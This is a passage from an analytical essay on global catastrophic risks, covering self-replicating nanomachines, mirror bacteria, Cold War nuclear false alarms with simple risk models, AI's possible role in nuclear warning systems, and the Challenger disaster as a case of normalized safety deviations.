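At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would double 36 times in ten hours, producing about 68.7 billion machines. Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. If they kept doubling at that rate, they would outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours, so something has to stop them long before that.

In the same book, he warned that artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days, and wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

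The arithmetic describes a machine in a bottle of chemicals and leaves out what happens when the chemicals run out. It also assumes that every copy works and that no machine wears out, whereas Freitas and Merkle expect real replicators to age or suffer damage. If half the copies made in each round didn't work, the ten-hour total would be 1.5³⁶, or about 2.2 million, instead of 68.7 billion. If more than a third of the working machines also broke down in each round, their numbers would shrink. Drexler's machine never stops copying, so its R has no upper limit. A real machine would have a finite R, and the arithmetic doesn't rule out a value below 1.

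### Joy's essay and Freitas's limits

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, and he urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

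Freitas (2000) responded to such worries with calculations in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). He started with a machine of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds, even faster than Drexler's. With unlimited supplies and no delay in reaching them, one such machine could turn the biosphere's carbon into more machines in about two hours. He then worked out what would slow this process down.

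Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run self-replicating machines, so the planet is fairly safe. Living matter is more vulnerable because it supplies both carbon and fuel, but other ingredients are scarcer in it. Published designs for such machines contain up to 41 times as much sulphur as living things do, so a machine limited by its sulphur supply could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself.

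Distance is a bigger obstacle for an accidental release than for a deliberate one. A laboratory accident would start at one site, and machines drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to spread from there around the world. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut the travel time to about 40 minutes but would take an enormous organised effort.

Freitas thought that waste heat was the most restrictive limit. He assumed that the machines release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they process. For a biosphere of 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, the total E is 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. The shortest time in which the machines could finish without heating the surface beyond a temperature T is therefore

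t = E/(AεσT⁴ − S).

Here A is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, and S is the power the surface receives from the sun. In this simplified model, the surface starts at about 8°C. Warming it by 4°C lets it radiate roughly 10¹⁶ more watts, and the conversion then takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas gives as 20 months.

The table applies the equation to other temperatures, and to machines that waste a thousand times less energy.

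| Warming | Time at 100 MJ per kilogram | Time at 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 16 years | 6 days |
| 4°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 16 days | 23 minutes |

Freitas chose 4°C because he considered it close to the threshold for immediate detection, and he concluded that replicators would have to take "many years" to escape thermal monitoring. At that pace, they might not outpace the biosphere's regrowth. Finishing in 16 years means consuming about 6% of the biosphere a year, and Freitas estimated that plants and other living things could regrow between 0.4% and 10% a year.

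The right-hand column is the weakest part of the argument. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be achievable in theory. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it and expected machines that consume such varied materials to waste energy. His expectation is plausible, but it is an assumption about engineering, and the reassuring timescale depends almost entirely on it.

Heat does not slow the early stages either. In one of Freitas's examples, machines that double every 100 seconds weigh 50 million tonnes in total before heat begins to slow them. A single machine would reach that mass in about 95 doublings, or less than three hours if supplies and travel cause no delay. The remaining 17 doublings take seven months. People would have those months to respond, but the machines would already be everywhere. People would also have to work out why the temperature was rising, and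 the Knight case shows that a visible symptom can remain unexplained for some time.

One of his other scenarios leaves much less time. "Grey dust" would consist of airborne machines that take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. With a copying time of about 46 minutes, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, roughly when instruments of the time would have noticed, and nearly all the rest about 3.5 hours later. The machines would then shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially, but the ground would already be dark by then.

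Such a machine would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Finney (2000), replying to Freitas on a mailing list, questioned whether anyone could build one, since most of the larger designs also need other elements. Freitas called building one very difficult. Still, the figure of 3.5 hours is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that every scenario he examined permits early detection. He suggested that better dust monitors could find the machines much sooner, but people would have to install the monitors beforehand.

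### Whether assemblers are possible

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could not work. In his view, a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space available, and the atoms they moved would stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In the *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003), he wrote that he planned to hold reactive molecules in position and let ordinary chemistry join them, not to pick up individual atoms. Smalley answered that position alone gives too little control over a reaction. Enzymes have that control, but they work in water, which limits what they can build.

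The two men also disagreed about the consequences of discussing the danger. In a passage Drexler quotes, Smalley urged people not to let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" frighten them away from nanotechnology. Drexler suspected Smalley was worried about research funding.

Drexler refutes the objection about fingers but does not show that an assembler would work, and nobody has built one. Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself from materials around it, but not that it could do so quickly while eating everything. Szabo writes in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that no bacterium is truly self-sufficient, because each depends on the food web around it. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient organism may be the lichen, which grows slowly. If generality reduces speed, as he suspects, then it would be hard for a replicator to be both fast and omnivorous, like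 the one in Drexler's warning.

In a 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible, and treated them as too remote a prospect to need regulation. That was a fair summary of the science at the time, but the lack of evidence did not show that such machines could never be built.

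### What a factory machine lacks

Also in 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which shifted the argument from whether replicators are possible to whether anyone would need them. Drexler (2004) summarises its message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that non-replicating machines are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. He still held that runaway replicators were physically possible. But if useful factories contain nothing close to one, a runaway could happen only if somebody designed it on purpose.

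To test this, compare a machine that makes parts in a factory with one that could survive outside.

| Function | Factory machine | Free-living replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and materials | Receives purified chemicals | Has to find and digest wood, soil or flesh |
| Movement | Stays in place | Has to reach new supplies |
| Instructions | Receives them from a computer | Has to carry a complete set |
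| Surroundings | Works in a sealed, clean space | Has to tolerate air, water and dirt |

Even Drexler's earlier designs lacked some of the functions in the right-hand column. One that Freitas and Merkle describe can build a complete copy of itself, but only while it floats in a bath of special chemicals. If the bath leaks, the machines that escape run out of these chemicals and can no longer copy themselves.

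Mutation is much more likely to supply one missing function than several. Suppose a machine needs four new functions, and each one appears by chance in one copy in a million. If the changes are independent, one copy in 10²⁴ would have all four, and 68.7 billion copies would almost certainly include none. If the machine lacked only one function, about 69,000 of those copies would have it.

These figures overstate what mutation could do. A single change might alter how fast an arm moves, but it would not produce a working digestive system. Selection built complicated abilities in small steps in Avida, but it could not easily build a digestive system that way, because half of one gives a machine no advantage in a factory that supplies purified chemicals. The extra parts would probably make the machine copy itself more slowly.

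Engineers can also remove most of the variation. A machine could compare its instructions with a checksum and refuse to build if they did not match. If one tape in 1,000 were randomly scrambled, a 32-bit checksum would have about a 1 in 60 chance of missing even one during Drexler's first ten hours. In a ton of replicators, however, several million scrambled tapes could pass. A 128-bit checksum would reduce that number to practically zero using almost no extra resources. Broadcast architecture, which sends the instructions from outside, goes further because a machine that escapes has no instructions to copy.

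This is a strong argument against an accidental runaway by factory machines. Freitas similarly called it "highly unlikely" that machines able to eat the biosphere would arise solely by accident. He made an exception for deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, because such experiments would supply the variation and selection that factory production lacks.

Even if a runaway replicator has to be deliberately designed, its designer need not intend it to run away. Morris designed his worm to spread but lost control of how fast it did. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from simple replicators that live on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the asphalt in roads. A company might want such a machine to clear scrap tyres, and cars would carry any escaped copies from road to road. The machine would already be able to feed, travel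 and copy its instructions outdoors, so a careless release would be enough to cause an accident. The likelihood of accidental grey goo therefore depends less on physics than on whether people refrain from building useful machines that can live outdoors.

### Whether people could contain it

Freitas proposed to fight replicators with other tiny machines, preferably ones that could not copy themselves. If a defender needs t seconds to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator needs τ seconds to make a copy, the defenders can hold a population of mass M steady if their own mass is at least

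D = (t/τ) · M.

The time t includes searching, so defenders need more mass relative to the replicators when replicators are rare. With τ at 1,000 seconds, defenders that take 10 seconds per replicator need only 1% of the replicators' mass, but when replicators are rare, t might be 10,000 seconds, and the defenders would need ten times the replicators' mass. Replicators are most worth catching while they are rare, so the formula makes early defence look easier than it would be.

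Freitas also calculated that examining every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take around 10²¹ machines and about 10 gigawatts of power. Joy had objected in his essay that a shield of this kind would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might attack the living things it was meant to protect. In response to calls to give up the research, Freitas and Merkle argued that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences.

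That reply is a reasonable objection to banning the whole field, but it is much weaker against a narrow ban, such as the immediate international moratorium that Freitas himself had called for on machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. Factories do not need such machines, so manufacturers would lose little by leaving them out. It is also far harder to build a defence that has to find every replicator than a factory machine that cannot forage.

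Drexler came to regret how much attention grey goo received. He wrote in 2004 that the scare had distracted people from more serious issues, such as competition between countries. A chapter on accidents and abuse from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, had warned people not to waste scarce alertness on illusory problems. That warning seems right for diamond-like machines that nobody can yet build.

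### Mirror bacteria

Bacteria can already do everything on the free-living side of the table. They feed themselves, many move, and each carries a complete set of instructions. Limited food and natural enemies keep them from covering the planet. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that somebody might eventually build bacteria with far fewer enemies.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Its internal chemistry would work the same way as an ordinary bacterium's, but its molecules would not fit those of other organisms.

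Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* alongside a long technical report on how feasible such bacteria are and what harm they could do to people, animals, plants and the environment. Members of the 38-person group later estimated in Think Global Health that it would take 10 to 30 years to build a mirror bacterium. They also noted that some of the people who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology.

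The danger comes from the poor fit between mirror molecules and ordinary ones. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shapes of their surface molecules, and might miss the mirror versions. Viruses that kill bacteria need their victim's machinery to reproduce, but a mirror cell could not use an ordinary virus's genes. An amoeba might swallow a mirror bacterium and then fail to digest it. The bacterium would be protected without doing anything, because these defences evolved against ordinary bacteria.

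The same poor fit would make feeding harder, because the bacterium could not use most ordinary sugars and amino acids. But it could use some nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol and the amino acid glycine. A type that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide would need even less from other organisms.

What matters is whether protection outweighs hunger. Let g be the rate at which the cells divide and d the rate at which they die. Their number B then changes at the rate

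dB/dt = (g − d)B,

and the average number of divisions before a cell dies is g/d, which serves as R here. For an ordinary species whose numbers are steady, g and d are equal. Suppose both are 1 per day. Now suppose a mirror version, short of food, divides at only a tenth of that rate, but its death rate falls by 95% because it has few enemies. Then g is 0.1, d is 0.05 and R is 2. The population doubles about every two weeks. If conditions stayed the same, one cell that avoided an early death would have tens of millions of descendants after a year.

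With these rates, the descendants of a single cell would die out half the time. If ten cells escaped, the chance of all ten lines dying out would be about 1 in 1,000. The mirror bacterium is a weak competitor by the usual standards, since it feeds poorly and grows a tenth as fast as its ordinary relative, but it still spreads. It has no goal and does not search for a way past immune defences. A model based only on the bacterium's capabilities would fail to predict the danger, because R depends on the death rate as much as on the growth rate.

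The numbers are invented, and the conclusion would reverse if death rates fell by less than growth rates did. If the death rate fell by only 80%, to 0.2, R would be 0.5 and every chain would end. Drying out, strong sunlight and starvation would still kill mirror bacteria, and some immune defences, such as stomach acid and bleach-like chemicals, would damage mirror molecules as readily as ordinary ones. The balance between growth and death would also differ between places, so a mirror bacterium might fail in soil but grow in an animal's blood, where glycerol and other usable nutrients are always present.

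Laboratory safeguards are less reassuring for the bacterium than for factory machines, because a mutated bacterium often survives, whereas most random changes to a factory machine would probably stop it from working. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a chemical found only in the laboratory. But if one cell in 100 million lost that dependence through mutation, a litre of dense culture, which holds about 10¹² cells, would contain around 10,000 that could live without the chemical. Two independent dependencies would cut the expected number to 0.0001, assuming that no single mutation defeats both.

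The uncertainty about g and d is also hard to resolve safely. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which do not copy themselves. But measuring how a whole mirror bacterium grows in soil or in an animal would require building one, and if it escaped during the test, it could cause the accident the test was meant to rule out. The engineers Carlsmith describes learned from crashed planes and exploded rockets, but the first failure with mirror bacteria might be too large to learn from.

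That difference is a reason to stop before anyone builds the organism, and stopping now would give up unusually little because no one can build it yet. Much useful work on mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, does not require a living mirror cell. Deciding which research to stop is harder, because techniques for making larger mirror molecules also bring a complete cell closer. After publishing the warning, some of its authors helped plan meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where other scientists could challenge the findings and discuss how to prevent the risk.

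## False warnings of nuclear attack

A false warning of nuclear attack could lead to harm on a global scale within an hour, because the weapons already exist and crews are ready to launch them. Unlike a mirror bacterium, it could do this without first making many copies of itself. The warning would be a trigger, a small failure that releases a much larger hazard already stored in another system. Wars that start this way are an example of leverage, one of the routes to global catastrophe that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe.

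The size of a trigger is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A spark that is harmless in an empty room can cause an explosion in a room full of gas. Similarly, a warning-system fault that lasts a few seconds could start a war if people act on the false warning before they discover the error.

### How the American system worked

The best-documented false alarms happened in the United States in 1979 and 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated them for the Senate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, and a few minutes later radars on the ground could detect the missile itself. A hot spot that caused a false alarm from a satellite would probably not cause one from a radar, so each could be used to check the other.

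The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from all the sensors and sent its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. All four posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the main radars that watched for missiles launched by submarines.

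A land-based Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the older radars about 15 (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). A missile launched from a submarine near the coast left much less time. After one false report of a launch off Oregon, the White House military aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*).

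Bombers could survive only if they took off before the first missiles landed, so Strategic Air Command sent crews to their aircraft even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Other decisions went through three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held the first, called a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference brought in the president.

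Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, officers held about 12 routine conferences a day and considered a possible threat to North America two or three times a week. Most of these conferences were part of normal operation, because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to other sources of heat. NORAD estimated that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these cases before June 1980.

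Two of the four threat assessment conferences had causes outside the computers. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles in a training exercise, and the area where one might land included part of North America. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that this conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

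### Test data on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its computers. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion and says that test software somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened.

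NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, because the test was designed to look like a real one. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon could also see data directly from the sensors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference then judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes and that the test data ran for only three.

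By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter in a memo that they had not, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had access to the military's reports, but his memo was also meant to reassure, so it is not conclusive.

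A well-known story about this alarm is probably about a later one. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told that 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. He was about to call the president when he learned that other sensors had detected nothing. In 2012, the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and involved displays of about 200 and then 2,020 missiles, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

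NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A separate facility prevents this accident but not every similar mix-up. In another incident, an operator's error left a switch set wrongly at a satellite station in Australia, and the station sent test data as real, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

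### A chip that added twos

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's backup centre briefly showed 9,000. Officers took no alert action. A second episode, on 3 June, lasted much longer. The table combines times from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, with details from Hart and Goldwater.

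| Time since first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, soon reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
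| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had good reason to doubt the displays, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD said early on that it had no sign of a launch. Its screen received data by another route, so the false numbers never appeared there. This helped NORAD give a correct answer but made the fault harder to find, because NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

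The response continued after officers had stopped believing the warning. Hart and Goldwater say that officers at all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong before the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference. They say he called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

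NORAD then reran the same equipment to find the fault, using new software meant to stop false messages. On 6 June the twos came back, and the software failed to stop them. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone had seen the same kind of error three days before. This time the Pentagon held only a missile display conference, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO also lists a threat assessment conference on that day, but Brown does not mention one, and neither do Hart and Goldwater.

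NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoided a common-mode failure. It changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct data before sending crews to their aircraft. The new message format was probably the most useful change. If NORAD had used it from the start, the broken chip would have produced a garbled line check, and nobody would have had to decide whether an attack was under way.

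### Sunlight on clouds

The errors behind the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 arose after the data had left the sensors, so officers could check the sensors directly and see that they had detected no attack. In the false alarm of 26 September 1983, the error was in a Soviet satellite's detection itself.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. The satellite watched American missile fields from a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. The bright reflections would have looked like rocket exhaust to the satellite.

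The computer reported one missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), he also noticed that no telescope or radar had confirmed the launches, and he told his commanders that the alarm was false.

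Radar was a weaker check than it seems, because Soviet radars could not detect an American missile until it rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. For the first half of the flight, a real attack and a false alarm would have looked the same on radar. Petrov's other reason for doubting the warning, the small number of missiles, would not have applied to the 1979 test data, which showed a mass attack.

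Pavel Podvig, who wrote the reconstruction with Forden and Postol, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information, although Petrov is often called the man who saved the world. The alert went automatically to higher command centres, and Petrov could neither approve nor veto a launch. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order, and would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. If Podvig is right, the most important barrier to a launch was the rule requiring that evidence. Petrov's judgement still mattered because it gave his superiors a reason to stop worrying before they took precautions of their own.

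The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite in a different orbit. Sunlight cannot reflect from the same cloud into both satellites at once, so the second satellite restored an independent check.

### A research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators, whose equipment was working properly, detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Early in its flight, the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

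The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which connects the president to military commanders. The alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to a launch decision, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the episode. A phone call to the right office beforehand would have prevented the alarm, whereas better sensors would only have shown a real rocket more clearly.

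### From a warning to a war

In these cases, the alarm spread without anyone misbehaving. The duty officer called a conference because the display showed missiles, and crews started engines because they were ordered to. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's decision prudent, since the aircraft might have had only minutes to escape. A step that protects one part of the system can put pressure on another, as happened with the relays in the 2003 blackout.

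The most dangerous link is between the two countries. Soviet officers could have detected American aircraft taking off and taken precautions, which American officers would then have detected. If each precaution caused more than one further precaution on average, R would be above 1. In 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials about such a chain reaction. One official said he hoped the Soviet Union's safeguards were as good as America's, but he could not promise that one would not happen.

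In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, the climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Most would starve, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other modellers dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less smoke would reach that height than Robock's group had calculated. Robock's group replied that the team had assumed too little fuel for the fires. The dispute is about famine in countries that no bomb hits. Even without a nuclear winter, the explosions would kill far more people than any other failure described so far.

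### Why the same alarm is more dangerous in a crisis

Officers judge an alarm partly by how likely an attack seemed before it. Bayes' rule describes how they should combine the two:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before it · h/f,

where h is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and f is the chance of an alarm if there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If an attack on a given day has a one in a million chance, an alarm raises that to only about 0.1%. If there is a crisis and the chance beforehand is one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50%.

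In that situation, if a second, independent sensor is just as accurate and detects nothing, the chance that an attack is under way falls from 50% to about 1%. This holds only if the second sensor has had time to detect any missiles and does not share the fault that caused the first alarm.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to war. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong first. The model combines the rate of false alarms, the frequency of crises and the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. One important assumption is whether leaders might launch at any time or only during a crisis.

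A much simpler version shows why that assumption matters. Let a be the number of serious false alarms a year, c the share of the time spent in crisis, and p and q the chances that an alarm leads to a launch in calm times and in a crisis. The probability of at least one such launch in a year is then

P = 1 − e^(−a[(1 − c)p + cq]).

Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months give a value of about 2.7 for a. The table uses invented launch probabilities. It also assumes that conferences continue at this rate and that crises take up 2% of the time, or about a week a year.

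| Launch chance per alarm, calm | Launch chance per alarm, crisis | Chance per year | Chance over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.008% | 0.3% |
| none | 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.06% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.8% | 27% |

The yearly chance varies by a factor of 100, although every row uses the same alarm rate. Records can supply that rate, but nobody has good data on the chance that leaders would launch. A model like this is therefore more useful for comparing safety measures than for estimating the total risk. In the third row, for example, crises account for about 95% of the risk, so a measure that works only in peacetime could remove only about 5% of it.

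### Sound checks or good luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was never close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980, because people recognised the error and many more steps lay between starting an engine and launching an attack. Brown reached a similar conclusion about November 1979, writing that the system corrects errors before they "cascade in a dangerous way". After June 1980 he was less confident in the computers but still trusted the people.

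The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, sees the same events as symptoms of deeper faults in the command system. He treats them as Perrow's "normal accidents" and argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that the organisation had failed. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched bombers or gone further. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

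Accounts differ even on how tense US-Soviet relations were. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was alarmed enough to write to Carter about the incident. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, worried about complacency because false alerts were not rare.

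The record of harmless alarms rules out a very dangerous system, but it is too short to distinguish a one-in-1,000 risk of war per alarm from a one-in-a-million risk. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had a 50% chance of ending in war, all four would still have passed safely about 6% of the time. The 147 display conferences on possible threats are better evidence, but even if each had a 2% chance of ending in war, there would have been about a 5% chance that none did.

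In each of the American false alarms, direct data from the sensors exposed a fault in the computers behind them within minutes. This is strong evidence that such a check can catch computer faults, but weak evidence about what happens when a sensor is itself wrong, as in 1983, or when officers already expect an attack. Sagan's warning is most convincing for those cases.

Extra checks can also delay or prevent a response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one. A country that fears losing its weapons or leaders before it can respond has a reason to want fewer checks.

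### AI in warning and command

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The United States did so in a 2022 policy review, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises still allow the use of AI in earlier steps, such as identifying a launch, combining sensor data or advising commanders.

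Automation of nuclear command predates modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker would still have had to act, but the National Security Archive notes that the design may have left little room for human safeguards.

AI could reduce false alarms. A program that had learned how sunlight reflects from clouds at different times of year might have dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 at once. But there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the program partly on simulations. It might then be especially confident that data like those of November 1979, which came from a simulation, showed a real attack.

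Fewer false alarms do not necessarily mean fewer mistaken launches. In the earlier example, suppose AI cuts false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The chance that an alarm during a crisis signalled a real attack would then rise from 50% to 91%. Officers would be right to take alarms more seriously, but they would also be more likely to act on the remaining false ones.

The American alarms ended because officers could compare NORAD's analysis with the sensors' own data. If command posts saw only an AI system's combined assessment of all the data, a person would still make the decision but would have no independent data to check the assessment against. Calling NORAD would not help much if its staff could not explain the assessment either. A separate display of the raw data would preserve the check if officers had the time and training to interpret it.

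AI's effect on decision time depends on how people use the minutes it saves. If a program identifies a launch three minutes sooner, leaders could use those minutes to wait for radar to confirm it. They could also face pressure to decide three minutes earlier, especially if they believe AI has made the other side's forces faster too. Leaders who wait for a nuclear explosion to confirm an attack before they launch gain less from a faster warning, but they need weapons and command posts that can survive a first strike.

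## Operators who work around safeguards

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers kept a fault from doing harm by checking the alarms against the sensors. People can also weaken a safeguard, usually because it slows them down and has never seemed to prevent anything. The people who run a system are agents, and they often look for a way past its barriers to get the day's work done, without intending to cause an accident. This contradicts an assumption behind the argument that accidents without an agent stay limited, which is that nothing in a failing system looks for a way past the barriers.

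### The Challenger launches

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second in case gas got past the first.

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier shuttle flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) explains why NASA kept launching. She calls the process the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. In each cycle, engineers found a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When another damaged ring turned up, the engineers compared it with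 the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original standard.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose each review accepts damage up to 10% worse than the last review did. If L₀ is the first limit, the limit after n further reviews is

L = 1.1ⁿ · L₀.

Seven reviews that each raise the limit by 10% almost double it, and 24 raise it nearly tenfold. A reviewer who compared each proposed limit with the original, L₀, would see the problem early.

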